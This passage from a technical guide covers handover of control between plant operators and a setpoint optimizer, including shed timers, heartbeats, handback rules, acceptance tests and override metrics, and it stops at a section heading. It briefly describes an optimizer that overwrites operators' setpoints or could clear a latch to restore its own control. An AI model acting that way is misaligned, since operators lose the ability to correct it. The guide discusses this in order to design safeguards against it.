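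The mathematics assumes that the system is linear, that the person reacts by a fixed linear rule that keeps it stable, and that the engineers already know how the inputs affect it. These conditions are rare in a plant. Abu-Khalaf and colleagues show that an earlier method, which tried to work without knowing how the inputs affect the system, can have several solutions, only one of which is right. Their software also has full access to the state of the system, while the person may see only part of it. On TC-101, the operator can see the product colour and the software cannot. In manual, the operator's action also replaces the software's instead of adding to it, as the mathematics assumes it does.

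Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer an expert's goals from the expert's actions. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to recover the operating policy of a crystallization process. The expert there was a predictive controller, which pursues the same objective every time. Operators on different shifts may pursue different objectives, so the method would probably need far more data to learn from them.

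A simpler approach would penalise the optimizer whenever an operator intervenes. It uses data the plant already has, and it would eventually discourage the optimizer from choosing 150 °C on the feed that darkens. But an override isn't always a correction. The operator who fixed the valve at 40 per cent did not object to the setpoint of 150 °C. Orseau and Armstrong likewise mention interruptions made to use a robot temporarily for some other task.

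Operators also intervene for comfort. Desborough and Miller observe that interventions often make a plant easier to run but move it further from its economic optimum. In a typical case they describe, a night operator retunes a controller and tells nobody. The day operator gets a stream of alarms from it and switches it to manual, which wastes some energy. A penalty for that switch would teach the optimizer to avoid the day shift's operating conditions, even though the retuning caused the problem. If the penalty covered every intervention, the optimizer could also learn to keep the wide safety margins it was meant to reduce.

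Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting all the manual periods is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose the tank has run at 154 °C a hundred times, and in twenty of those runs the operator switched to manual because the product was darkening. If those twenty are deleted, 154 °C looks harmless in the remaining eighty.

It is better to keep the data and label each period with the reason for it:

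| Why the loop was in manual | What the model can learn | How to use the period |
|---|---|---|
| Sticking valve | How the tank responds to a fixed valve position | Train on the valve position, with no penalty |
| Product darkening | That 150 °C was wrong for this feed | Treat it as a correction once the laboratory confirms it, and give the model a measurement that identifies the feed |
| Failed temperature sensor | Nothing about temperature | Leave out the temperature readings |
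| Operator wanted a wider margin | What operators are comfortable with | Discuss it with them before using it |
| Planned maintenance | When the loop will be unavailable | Give the optimizer the schedule in advance |

The row on darkening may be the most valuable, because it can reveal gaps in the control scheme as well as the model. For this reason, Siang and colleagues recommend studying how operators respond by hand to off-specification product.

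Planned maintenance is an exception to the rule that an optimizer should act as if nobody will interrupt it again. If a technician will take TC-101 out of service at 10:00, the optimizer should prepare, perhaps by moving the tank to a temperature it can hold with the valve fixed. Orseau and Armstrong left scheduled interruptions for future work and thought these might need a completely different solution.

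An optimizer that retrains every night would otherwise train on new manual periods before anyone has labeled them. The plant can set these periods aside until the process engineer has reviewed them, perhaps once a week, and then release them for training. Leaving out a few hours of recent data until then does much less harm than training for a month on commands that never reached the plant.

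## Handing control back to the optimizer

Once maintenance has freed the sticking valve on TC-101, the operator returns the loop to automatic and the PID controller runs the tank again. Giving the setpoint back to the optimizer is a separate step. The plant has to decide who may take that step and whether the control system may ever take it without a person's approval.

### When the return may be automatic

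The answer depends on what ended the optimizer's control:

| What ended optimizer control | May the loop return automatically? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An operator took over | No | The control system can't detect whether the operator's reason still applies |
| The optimizer's signal stopped | Only after a short gap, and only if nobody has changed the loop since | A network fault doesn't make the optimizer's setpoints wrong, but a long gap leaves it with old data |
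| The process crossed a limit | No | The optimizer will probably make the same move again |
| A safety trip acted | Never | People have to find the cause and restart the equipment first |

A timed hold is a reasonable exception to the first row if a bad setpoint on that loop only wastes a few euros. The third row covers problems in the process itself, such as a tank that gets too hot under optimizer control. If the optimizer only requests a value outside its clamps, the limiter can reject the value and the optimizer can keep running.

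After a trip, people can easily confuse permission to restore steam with permission to hand control back to the optimizer. Resetting the trip at 170 °C makes steam available to the tank again, but it doesn't show that the optimizer is fit to control the temperature. If the loop's target mode is still remote cascade, the loop may accept the optimizer's setpoint as soon as the steam returns. The trip should therefore also take the loop out of remote cascade and change its target mode, so that the optimizer can't regain control until an operator requests it.

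### How a shed timer works

A loop has no direct sign that a distant computer has crashed. It can only measure the time since the last setpoint arrived. In Fieldbus, as NI describes it, this works as follows:

1. The supervisory computer writes a setpoint to RCAS_IN, and a timer restarts.
2. If no new write arrives within the time set in SHED_RCAS, the loop leaves remote cascade.
3. A setting called SHED_OPT determines which mode the loop drops to.
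4. The same setting determines whether the loop goes back when the writes resume.

Each value the computer writes must also have the right status. ManualsOnline's *PID Function Block*, a troubleshooting table, attributes unwanted shedding to a computer that doesn't write a value marked "good cascade" in time, or to a timer that is set too low. A computer that sends fresh values with the wrong status will therefore still lose control of the loop. The timer is set in the device's resource block, and Rosemount explains that each device has only one such block. Two loops in the same device must therefore share a timeout, even if a fast program writes to one and a slow optimizer writes to the other.

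SHED_OPT offers four destinations:

| Option | Where the loop goes | Result for TC-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal shed | The next mode up the priority order that is in the permitted field | Automatic, unless cascade is also permitted |
| Shed to auto | Automatic | The controller keeps adjusting the steam valve |
| Shed to manual | Manual | The valve stays where it is |
| Shed to retained | The next mode up the priority order that is in the target field | Automatic, if the target field includes it |

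Rockwell Automation's *Fieldbus Solutions for Integrated Architecture* lists cascade directly above remote cascade in priority, followed by automatic and, further up, manual. If engineers have left cascade in the permitted field, a normal shed could therefore switch TC-101 to cascade, which needs a setpoint from another loop that may not exist; "shed to auto" avoids this.

Each option comes in two versions, and ManualsLib's *Parameter description* for the block that drives a valve lists all eight. With "normal return", the block goes back to remote cascade when the fault ends, while "no return" leaves it in the mode it dropped to. Another setting, "uninitialized", keeps the block from entering remote cascade at all, so it is one to check when a loop does not go back to the optimizer.

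Normal return can overwrite an operator's setpoint. Suppose TC-101 has a six-minute timer and sheds to automatic:

| Time | Event | Actual mode | Setpoint in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The optimizer writes 150 °C and then crashes | Remote cascade | 150 °C |
| 10:06 | The timer runs out | Automatic | 150 °C |
| 10:10 | The operator sees the product darkening and enters 146 °C | Automatic | 146 °C |
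| 10:20 | The optimizer restarts and writes 150 °C | Remote cascade | 150 °C |

The operator had no reason to change the mode at 10:10, because the loop was already in automatic. But the target mode was still remote cascade, so the optimizer's first write returned the loop to that mode. With "no return", the shed at 10:06 would have changed the target to automatic, and the setpoint would have stayed at 146 °C. "No return" is the safer choice for TC-101. A plant that wants loops to return to remote cascade automatically after short gaps can build this into the DCS, with logic that first checks whether anybody has changed the setpoint or mode.

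Shedding to automatic normally leaves the last remote setpoint in place. If the optimizer wrote 155 °C just before it crashed, the loop will continue to hold 155 °C. The plant therefore needs an alert when a loop sheds, and perhaps a fallback setpoint. Google's cooling system dealt with the same problem by returning the whole plant to its earlier rules.

### Timeouts for an optimizer that writes every five minutes

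A shed timer works well with a computer that writes every second or two, but less well with an optimizer that writes every five minutes.

With a 15-second timeout, TC-101 sheds 15 seconds after every write. If normal return is on, the loop spends 5 per cent of its time in remote cascade and sheds 288 times a day. Operators would soon ignore the alerts. If the loop sheds to manual, the steam valve is frozen for 285 of every 300 seconds. With "no return", the loop sheds once, 15 seconds after the operator hands it over, and does not go back to remote cascade.

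Raising the timeout to 15 minutes stops the shedding, but if the optimizer crashes, its last setpoint can stay in force for the full 15 minutes. Suppose the optimizer wrongly raises the setpoint from 150 to 155 °C and then crashes. The tank has a 10-minute time constant, so it completes 78 per cent of the change before the timer runs out and reaches 153.9 °C.

The solution is to send a heartbeat separately from the setpoints, using a counter that the optimizer increases every 10 seconds even when it has no new setpoint to write. The DCS ends the optimizer's control if the counter hasn't changed for 30 seconds, so a single lost message isn't enough to end it.

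| Arrangement | Effect in normal running | Time from a crash to a shed |
|---|---|---|
| 15-second timeout on setpoints | The loop sheds after every write | At most 15 seconds, but a crash looks the same as a normal gap |
| 15-minute timeout on setpoints | None | 10 to 15 minutes |
| 10-second heartbeat with a 30-second timeout | None | 20 to 30 seconds |

With the heartbeat, the tank in the example has warmed by only about 0.2 °C when the operator gets the alert.

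A heartbeat can also give false reassurance. If a small communications program increases the counter, the heartbeat will continue after the optimizer's calculation has frozen. The optimizer should therefore also send the time of its last completed calculation, and the DCS should check both:

```
every second, in the DCS:
    if the heartbeat counter has changed:  silence = 0
    else:                                  silence = silence + 1

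    if silence < 30 and the last calculation is under 6 minutes old:
        keep the optimizer's last accepted setpoint fresh
    else:
        stop refreshing it, let the loop shed, and alert the operator
```

In Fieldbus, the DCS must keep refreshing RCAS_IN because the loop's shed timer monitors that input, not the heartbeat. While both checks pass, the DCS can copy the last accepted setpoint into RCAS_IN every five seconds, which allows a 15-second shed timeout to work properly. If the heartbeat stops, the DCS stops copying after 30 seconds and the loop sheds within another 15. Programming the copying without the checks disables the shed timer, because the loop will receive the old setpoint indefinitely.

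### Honeywell's and Rockwell's settings

Other makers treat shedding differently. Honeywell's *UDC2800 Universal Digital Controller* (2023) covers a small stand-alone controller that sheds when messages from a host computer stop. According to Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings*, the equivalent settings in the company's newer PID instruction respond to failed signals and interlocks.

| Setting | Honeywell UDC2800 | Rockwell PPID |
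|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No message from the host within the shed time | A failed output, measurement or setpoint, or an interlock |
| Timer | Up to 85 seconds; zero means never | None among the listed triggers |
| Mode afterwards | The previous mode, manual or automatic | Unchanged, manual only, or a choice of automatic and manual |
| Output afterwards | In manual, the previous output or a failsafe value | Depending on the trigger, the last value, a configured value or no action |
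| Setpoint afterwards | The last one the controller used, or the last one from the computer | Depending on the trigger, the last value, a configured value, the process variable or no action |
| Return | A new write from the computer puts it back in charge | Automatic when the signal recovers, unless engineers select a latch |

Honeywell counts the shed time in periods of a third of a second, with a maximum of 255 periods, or 85 seconds. If the optimizer writes only every five minutes, the loop would therefore shed at every setting except zero, which disables the timer. A 30-second timeout is 90 periods and needs something to write more often, such as a gateway that passes on the heartbeat.

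Most registers in this controller are in a type of memory that tolerates about 100,000 writes. A 10-second heartbeat sent as repeated writes to an ordinary setpoint register would reach that limit in under 12 days. The gateway therefore has to write to the separate register for computer setpoints, which has no such limit.

The UDC2800 locks its keypad while the computer controls it, but the operator can still press the manual/automatic key to enter an emergency manual mode and set the output. Engineers should test whether the computer's next write ends that mode, because an operator who takes over in an emergency needs to keep control.

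Rockwell Automation's instruction has no built-in timer for late setpoints, so engineers have to add one. The controller's program can monitor the optimizer's heartbeat signal and give the operator ownership of the loop if the signal stops. Engineers also need to check the defaults for a failed setpoint. The instruction holds the last good setpoint and output without changing mode, so a loop can appear to be in automatic while its valve stays still.

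The latches for failed signals are off by default, so the loop resumes as soon as the signal is good. If they are on, somebody has to reset the loop first. But programs and external computers can also send reset commands, so the optimizer's account should not have access to those commands. Otherwise, the optimizer could clear the latch and restore its own control.

### Four rules for handback

After an operator takeover, a plant can choose among four rules:

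| Rule | How the optimizer regains TC-101 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator request only | The operator presses a button and the loop switches at once | The optimizer may not be ready |
| Timer | The loop returns after, say, an hour | The fitter may still be working on the valve |
| Condition | The loop returns when a measurement is back to normal | The measurement may recover although the cause remains |
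| Request and acceptance | The operator asks, and the loop switches once the optimizer confirms that it is ready | There are more messages to go wrong |

The condition rule can make a loop cycle between the DCS and the optimizer, even though it seems to deal with the cause directly. Suppose the present feed must stay below 152 °C, and the optimizer, which has no information about the limit, keeps choosing 155 °C. At 152 °C the DCS takes over the loop and sets 150 °C, and at 151 °C it returns the loop to the optimizer. With the 10-minute time constant, the tank takes 6.9 minutes to cool from 152 to 151 °C and 2.9 minutes to warm up again. The optimizer would lose and regain control about six times an hour, and the tank would keep returning to its limit. A plant that uses this rule should at least require an operator's approval after the second exit.

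The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a warning about returning control to automation after a short timer. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down by moving the tailplane. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated it repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with their trim switches, but the US National Transportation Safety Board explained in a 2019 safety report that it could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 airworthiness directive required new software that compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and lets pilots control pitch with the control column alone.

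For most optimizers, request and acceptance is the best rule. It resembles the request flag in Honeywell's older control system, but the DCS makes the final switch:

1. The operator presses "Return to optimizer" for TC-101.
2. The DCS checks the loop's mode and gives the request a number, such as 57.
3. The optimizer reads the current values, recalculates, and replies with the number 57 and its first setpoint.
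4. The DCS checks that setpoint, switches the loop to remote cascade, and shows the operator that the handback is complete.
5. If no valid reply arrives within 60 seconds, the DCS cancels the request and the operator keeps the loop.

If a calculation takes 40 seconds, as in the earlier example, the time limit leaves 20 seconds to spare. The limit also prevents the optimizer from accepting an old request an hour later, when the operator may have changed the setpoint again.

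The DCS may have to make the switch in step 4 anyway. Rosemount lists manual, automatic, cascade and out of service as the modes engineers can let operators select, but not remote cascade. For hazardous loops, Rockwell Automation offers a setting that requires confirmation of operator commands, with up to two electronic signatures. Engineers should check that the confirmation step doesn't also delay a takeover.

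### How a handover message can go wrong

Baumgart and Punnekkat's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, published by the University of York, applies STPA to a quarry where driverless vehicles carry rock between two crushers. A fleet-control system normally directs the vehicles. To move one for repair, a remote operator requests control from the fleet system. If the fleet system grants the request, it sends the vehicle an "Approve Checkout" message, which instructs it to follow the remote control. When the operator gives the vehicle back, the fleet system instructs it to follow fleet commands again.

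An accidental "Approve Checkout", perhaps from a software fault or a transmission error, switches the vehicle to remote control when no remote operator has asked for it. The vehicle could then be moving with nobody in control. An accidental request is also dangerous, because the fleet system may release a vehicle to an operator without the operator knowing. A delayed request would only frustrate the operator. In their first session on this small example, the analysts found 15 unsafe control actions, which are hypothetical hazards rather than incidents from a working quarry.

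TC-101 can end up like the uncontrolled vehicle if the loop is in remote cascade while the optimizer's record still shows the operator in charge. The operator has handed over the loop but the optimizer doesn't write to it, so the setpoint stays where it was. An ordinary heartbeat won't reveal the problem because the optimizer is running normally. The DCS should therefore keep the only official record of who controls the loop. The optimizer should include its own record in its heartbeat, and the DCS should alert the operator if the two differ.

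Baumgart and Punnekkat warn that STPA can also miss inconsistent states and deadlocks, in which each side waits for the other. A handback can easily deadlock if the loop enters remote cascade only after receiving a fresh setpoint and the optimizer writes only once the loop is in remote cascade, even though each rule is sensible by itself. The numbered exchange avoids this because the optimizer sends its first setpoint before the loop changes mode. To find such cases, Baumgart and Punnekkat suggest Petri nets, diagrams that track which combinations of states a system can reach. With only a few states on each side, a plant may be able to list the combinations by hand.

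### Delegating control in an air-separation plant

In *Shadow operator*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2023) studied handovers between operators and a supervisor program they built to train operators at a plant in Nanjing. The plant separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon for a steelworks. Changing the oxygen output by 5 per cent takes an operator 80 to 100 actions in 20 minutes, and a badly coordinated change can let nitrogen block part of the process.

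In one exercise, a trainee raised the oxygen flow much faster than the air and nitrogen flows, and an argon measurement that warns of trouble began to climb. The trainee then gave control to the program. The measurement kept rising at first because the process responds slowly, but the program brought it back to normal and returned control to the trainee. By design, the program keeps control until the operator asks for it. This single simulated run shows that such an exchange can work, but not how often it does.

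In another exercise, the program was set to make mistakes during three load changes, and two novices had to take over. Even the fastest takeover came 114 seconds after the mistake, since the effects took time to appear. The novice trained by the program reacted sooner than the one trained by a skilled operator, but with only one person trained each way, the difference could easily come from the individuals. The delay is more useful for planning a handback, because an operator who watches the screen for only a minute after the optimizer's first write could leave before the effects of a mistake appear.

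The same plant had a real accident with its automatic controller, which was predictive but had no learned policy. An important measurement was reading about 2.6 per cent below the true value, so the controller made the wrong moves. The operators didn't recognise the problem until an alarm sounded, and then switched the controller off. Their manual recovery was slow, and the plant crossed its second safety limit, at which production must stop. The accident lasted six hours and sent low-purity oxygen to the steelworks. An instrumentation engineer calibrated the faulty measurement by hand, and the operator gave control back to the controller once conditions were stable.

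Without that calibration, the controller would have started again with the same false reading, no matter how stable the plant looked. Stability alone is weak evidence that a handback is safe, because the operator may be the one keeping the process stable.

### A checklist for re-engagement

Before TC-101 goes back to the optimizer, the operator and the DCS should check five things:

| Check | Why it matters | On TC-101 |
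|---|---|---|
| Somebody has resolved the cause | Otherwise the optimizer may repeat the move that led to the takeover | Maintenance has tested the valve, or the laboratory has approved the new feed at 150 °C |
| The loop and those below it are in the right mode | A setpoint has no effect if a lower loop is in manual | TC-101 and any steam-flow loop below it are following their setpoints |
| The optimizer has started from current values | An old internal command can cause a jump | The command equals the setpoint in use, 146 °C, and not the 162 °C it reached through windup |
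| The first move is small | A mistake does less harm, and the operator has time to reverse it | At most 0.5 °C in the first cycle |
| The operator knows what will happen | An unexpected move can look like a fault | The screen shows "146 °C now, 146.5 °C next, 150 °C expected in 40 minutes" |

The DCS can perform the middle three checks and block the handback if one fails. The first usually needs a person. A tick box labelled "cause resolved" is easy to tick without looking, so the screen should show the recorded reason for the takeover and require the operator to enter what has changed. If the operator lowered the setpoint because the product darkened, an entry of "temperature stable" doesn't show that the cause of the darkening has been resolved.

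The limit on the first move should cover all twelve of the optimizer's setpoints. While the operator held TC-101, the optimizer adjusted the other eleven to suit it, and it may move them all when the hold ends. Limiting only TC-101 to half a degree would still allow the preheater to change by six.

Plant staff also have to choose whether to return loops one at a time or together. Returning them one at a time makes a fault easier to trace, but strongly linked loops are harder to run under divided control. In another exercise that Yang and colleagues describe, a trainee took over one of ten adjustments while the program kept the other nine. The trainee handled it badly, the gas flows stopped rising together, and the process fluctuated. Strongly linked loops should probably go back to the optimizer as a group, starting with small moves.

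After the switch, the operator should stay with the loop long enough to see a result, which on TC-101 means about 30 minutes.

### When the person who took control has gone home

Suppose the day operator takes control of TC-101 from the optimizer at 16:30, enters 146 °C, forgets to record a reason and leaves at 18:00. The night operator finds a steady tank, good product and an optimizer that calculates a setpoint of 150 °C. From the screen, the 146 °C hold looks out of date, but the product may be good only because of it.

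The hold should belong to the console position rather than to the person. The night operator then inherits the setpoint and can release the hold without waiting until morning for permission. If the DCS ties the hold to a login instead, the day operator could release it just by logging out. Engineers should check how the DCS assigns holds before the optimizer goes live.

The night operator has the right to release the hold but doesn't know why it was set. To find out, the operator can phone the day operator, read the maintenance log or ask for a laboratory sample. If none of these explains the hold, it should stay until the process engineer can look at it. By the earlier figures, an unnecessary hold on TC-101 costs only about €60 over a 12-hour night.

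Operators should also avoid handing a loop back near the end of a shift. The setpoint needs about 40 minutes to climb from 146 to 150 °C, and the effect of the last move takes another 30 minutes to appear. An operator who hands the loop back at 17:45 will have left before the tank reaches 150 °C. It is better to finish the handback by about 16:45 or leave it to the night shift. If a request is still waiting for the optimizer's acceptance at 18:00, the DCS should cancel it so that the loop doesn't switch to the optimizer on the night operator's shift because of someone else's request.

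## Testing the arrangement and watching it in service

Every protection for TC-101 depends on settings that somebody can get wrong, so engineers should test the protections together before the optimizer goes live. Most plants will at least check that operators can stop the optimizer, but a plant can pass that check and still lose every setpoint its operators enter.

### Why a working stop button isn't enough

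Suppose TC-101 has no hold and the last write wins. A tester stops the optimizer and enters a setpoint of 146 °C. An hour later, the setpoint is still 146 °C because nothing else has written to it. If the optimizer were running, it would overwrite the entry within five minutes.

The stop button only has to end all of the optimizer's writes at once. To keep an operator's change to a single setpoint in place, the control system has to detect the entry and block the optimizer's writes to that setpoint while the optimizer continues to adjust the other eleven.

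A test of a single change can also pass by accident. If the optimizer also calculates 146 °C, the setpoint will stay there even if nothing protects the operator's entry. The tester should look up the value the optimizer is currently calculating and enter one at least 2 °C away from it. The test should run for an hour, which covers twelve writes, and the final setpoint should match the entry to within 0.1 °C. A tester who waited five minutes and accepted a difference of half a degree would pass an optimizer that was moving the setpoint back by 0.5 °C per cycle.

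### Ten acceptance tests

The table applies when the optimizer writes to a spare tag and the DCS copies the value to TC-101 only while no operator is holding the setpoint. The other settings are those recommended earlier, including a 30-second heartbeat timeout and a 0.5 °C limit on the first move after a handback.

| Test and action | Expected result | Evidence to keep | Where to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
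| **Change just before a write:** enter 146 °C five seconds before the optimizer's next write | The setpoint stays at 146 °C for an hour and the screen shows a hold | Setpoint trend at one-second intervals; event log with sources | Simulator, then live plant |
| **Change during the calculation:** enter 146 °C 20 seconds after the optimizer reads the setpoints | The controller refuses the new value for TC-101, and the optimizer recalculates the other eleven before sending them | Change counter; refused writes; optimizer's log | Simulator |
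| **Hold without a change:** press "Hold" at 150 °C when the optimizer wants 152 °C | The setpoint stays at 150 °C for an hour | Screenshot of the optimizer's choice; setpoint trend | Simulator |
| **An hour in manual:** fix the output at 40 per cent, then return the loop to automatic and hand it back | The optimizer sends only back-calculated values in manual, and its first move afterwards is at most 0.5 °C | Trends of mode, output, setpoint and command; labels in the training data | Simulator, then live plant |
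| **Lost connection:** unplug the optimizer's network cable for ten minutes and enter 146 °C meanwhile | The operator gets an alert within 30 seconds, and 146 °C is still in force after reconnection | Alarm log; setpoint trend | Live plant |
| **Optimizer restart during a hold:** hold 146 °C and restart the software | The hold survives and the DCS accepts no write to TC-101 | Hold record before and after; refused writes | Simulator, then live plant |
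| **Two consoles:** enter 146 °C at one console and 147 °C at another five seconds later | Both consoles show 147 °C, one hold and the position that set it | Screenshots from both consoles; order of entries in the log | Simulator with two consoles, or live plant |
| **Release at shift change:** request handback 30 seconds before the change and delay the optimizer's reply past it | The DCS cancels the request, and the incoming operator inherits the hold and its reason | Request number; cancellation time; incoming operator's screen | Simulator |
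| **Bad writes:** send 302 and NaN to TC-101, and 150 to a loop that isn't on the optimizer's list | The DCS rejects all three and raises an alarm | Rejected writes; setpoints before and after | Simulator; live only on loops that are out of service |
| **Working around a hold:** hold 146 °C and watch the optimizer's other setpoints for an hour | Nothing in the same hold group moves, and the screen lists any other moves | Trends of all twelve setpoints | Simulator, then live plant |

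The team should agree on the expected results before testing starts. Otherwise a tester who sees the setpoint creep to 146.5 °C may decide that this is close enough.

### What a simulator can and can't test

A useful simulator runs a copy of the DCS logic and the real optimizer software against a model of the plant. It suits tests that depend on exact timing and tests that send bad writes, which nobody should send to a working tank.

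Random timing needs many attempts. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of operator changes, the chance that *n* randomly timed tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of catching it, engineers need:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

With the 40-second gap between reading and writing described earlier, *p* is 40/300 and 21 tests are enough. If a second read has cut the gap to half a second, *p* is 1/600 and about 1,800 tests are needed. At one test per five-minute cycle, that takes just over six days, so a script should do the testing, preferably on a simulator that runs faster than real time. Deliberately entering the value inside the gap takes far fewer attempts, but it only tests gaps that somebody already knows about.

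The live plant has faults that a simulator's designers didn't include. *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*, by Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues, describes software that writes corrections and setpoints to building controls, and its field trials in 44 buildings. One older controller did not accept the software's commands, though a simulated controller probably would have. Its memory chip could be erased only a limited number of times, and the team suspects that somebody had disabled lower-priority writes to make the chip last longer.

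Vendors often add a shadow mode stage between the simulator and live control, in which the software reads live data and logs the actions it calculates without carrying them out. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, plans such a stage before the software takes supervised control of a few non-critical machines. Imubit's *Advanced Process Control, Reinvented with AI* allows one to two weeks for a similar stage and suggests judging it by prediction accuracy and operators' confidence in the software's decisions.

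Shadow mode is a good test of the model, but it can't show whether the optimizer will overwrite an operator's change, because the software isn't writing anything. The first live test of this has to wait until the optimizer has direct control. It is best done in the first hour, on one loop, with a setpoint that the process engineer has approved. Engineers should repeat it, along with the restart test, after each update to the optimizer or the DCS.

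### Six measures for service

Acceptance tests check a few cases on particular days. The plant can find conflicts that develop later by calculating six measures from its event log each month.

The figures below come from an invented month. The plant has twelve optimized setpoints, a five-minute cycle and 30 days of data, which gives 8,640 loop-hours. Its operators have to press a button to set a hold, and its optimizer doesn't check whether a loop is in manual.

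| Measure | Formula | Invented month |
|---|---|---|
| Operator changes overwritten | Changes overwritten / all operator changes | 63 / 180 = 35% |
| Repeat entries within an hour | Entries that repeat an operator's value on the same setpoint within 60 minutes / all operator changes | 45 / 180 = 25% |
| Median hold length | Middle value when the holds are in order of length | 3 hours, from 40 holds |
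| Holds past expiry | Holds that outlast their expiry or review time without renewal / all holds | 6 / 40 = 15% |
| Writes sent to loops in manual | Writes of the optimizer's own values to loops in manual / optimizer cycles those loops spent in manual | 1,008 / 1,008 = 100% |
| Time under optimizer control | Loop-hours under optimizer control / all loop-hours | 8,294 / 8,640 = 96% |

A change counts as overwritten if another source cancels at least half of it within an hour and no operator has released the setpoint. An hour is long enough to catch both an optimizer that reverses the change in small steps and one that produces the sawtooth described earlier.

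The 63 overwritten changes came from 18 conflicts, in which operators entered the same value 3.5 times on average before they stopped trying. If each entry lasted two and a half minutes, all 63 took up about 2.6 loop-hours, or 0.03 per cent of the month's loop-hours, and the plant counted that time as optimizer control because no hold was in place. A manager who saw only the last row would therefore think the project was a success.

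Fixing the problem would lower the optimizer's share of control time. If each of the 18 conflicts had become a three-hour hold, the optimizer would have lost another 54 loop-hours and its share would have fallen to 95.4 per cent. A bonus or vendor contract tied to that share would therefore reward the plant for letting the optimizer overwrite its operators' settings.

The plant should also calculate the measures for each loop, because an overall average can hide large differences between loops. In the invented month, operators lost 35 per cent of their changes overall. They lost 48 of 60 (80 per cent) on TC-101 and 15 of 120 (12.5 per cent) on the other eleven loops combined.

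The median hold length has a similar weakness. The six holds that went past expiry lasted a total of 160 hours, well over half of the 262 hours that operators held setpoints, but the median would be the same if they had lasted ten times as long. Holds still open at the end of the month should count at their length so far, or the longest ones will be missing.

It also helps to measure how widespread holds are separately from how long they last. In *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this for faults in more than 60,000 pieces of heating and cooling equipment. They calculated the share of equipment that ever had a given fault, and then the average share of time that the affected equipment spent with it. The most common faults were not always the most persistent. If the invented plant's holds occurred on eight of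 its twelve setpoints, 67 per cent of setpoints would have had a hold, and those setpoints would have been held for an average of 4.5 per cent of the time.

The choice of denominator matters most for writes to loops in manual. The optimizer sent about 100,500 writes that month, and only 1,008 of them, or 1 per cent, went to loops in manual. But those loops spent 1,008 cycles in manual, so the optimizer wrote to them on every cycle and never took account of the mode. The target for this measure is zero, excluding back-calculated values.

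#### Service factor and what the log must record

Engineers who maintain conventional advanced control often use a single figure called the service factor, which usually means the share of time a controller is on. A patent, *Performance monitoring of advanced process control systems*, instead defines it as the number of variables the controller is manipulating divided by the number available. Under that definition, a plant with three of twelve setpoints on hold has a service factor of 75 per cent, even if the optimizer has been on all month. A reviewer should check which definition each plant uses before comparing them.

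All of these measures need a log of who changed what. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals mainly with robots, recommends recording who acted, why control changed and which later results can fairly count as evidence about the earlier decision. It describes a training method that gives a robot's policy no credit for a success that came after a person took over. A plant needs the same rule when evaluating its optimizer. If an operator saves a batch by lowering TC-101 to 146 °C, the good batch shouldn't count in the optimizer's favour.

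The log also has to be preserved. *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems* (2016), an interview study of building operators, reports that the management systems stored past operator actions but limited the number of entries. A plant with such a system should export the log before the system loses old entries.

### How to read an override rate

Operators at the invented plant changed optimized setpoints six times a day. If the rate fell to three a day the next month, managers might conclude that operators now trusted the optimizer. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), a plan for an advisory system at the particle-physics laboratory CERN, treats fewer manual interventions as a goal.

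But operators in the invented month gave up in all 18 conflicts. If they make half as many changes the next month and still lose 35 per cent of them, resignation is a more likely explanation than trust. Several causes can produce the same rate, and the plant needs other evidence to tell them apart:

| Override rate | Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The optimizer performs well and operators trust it | The few changes operators make do last, product quality is good, and operators can say when they would step in |
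| Low | Operators have given up | Many changes were overwritten before the rate fell; limits have narrowed, or operators now stop the whole optimizer or use manual more often |
| Low | Operators don't know how to take a setpoint | They can't do it unaided in a drill |
| High | The model is poor or lacks a constraint | Every crew overrides the same loops in the same conditions |
| High | A crew is unfamiliar with the optimizer | One crew overrides far more than the others, and the gap closes after training |
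| High | Operators blame the optimizer for an incident | The rate jumps on one date, with no change in the model's accuracy |

Small differences between crews' counts may be due to chance. Four crews making 180 changes would average 45 each. If the changes were independent, chance would typically move a crew's count up or down by about √45, or 7. Counts of 38 and 52 are therefore no evidence of a difference, but a count of 90 would be. Repeat entries for the same conflict aren't independent, so the plant should count each conflict once before comparing crews.

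Operators who are unfamiliar with the advanced controller may have missed the training. Boder has met some who first saw it when they came on shift after a long break or a job outside the control room. He considers it reasonable for them to switch off something they don't understand, and recommends keeping a list of every operator who still needs training.

How a plant introduces the software can matter too. *IOGRUCloud* (2026) describes a climate-control platform that has run for seven years in more than 30 indoor growing facilities. Facilities that began with observation only and added autonomy over several weeks gave their operators time to build confidence. Those that tried to go straight to autonomous control had more resistance and more frequent manual overrides. The facilities weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

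Operators may also override a control policy that passes all its technical tests. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes software that has trained and deployed control policies in car factories since 2023. Before deploying a policy, the software normally scores it for operator trust, with a penalty based on the average change in setpoint. The developers turned this off during a six-month evaluation at one factory, and operators overrode 23 per cent of the deployed policies. All of those policies had met the thresholds for accuracy and process capability, a measure of how well a process stays within its specification.

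The developers conclude that operators' acceptance has to be part of the score. That is plausible, but the accuracy tests may also have left out something the operators knew about, in which case some of the overrides were right. Knowing why operators overrode the policies would help to decide between the two explanations. The 23 per cent is a share of policies, and a policy overridden once counts the same as one overridden fifty times, so the figure isn't comparable with the 35 per cent in the invented month.

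*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that takeovers can become rarer while people spend more time on corrections, audits, calibration and approvals. A plant that wants to know how much human work its optimizer needs should record those hours as well as the override rate.

### Published figures on overrides in buildings

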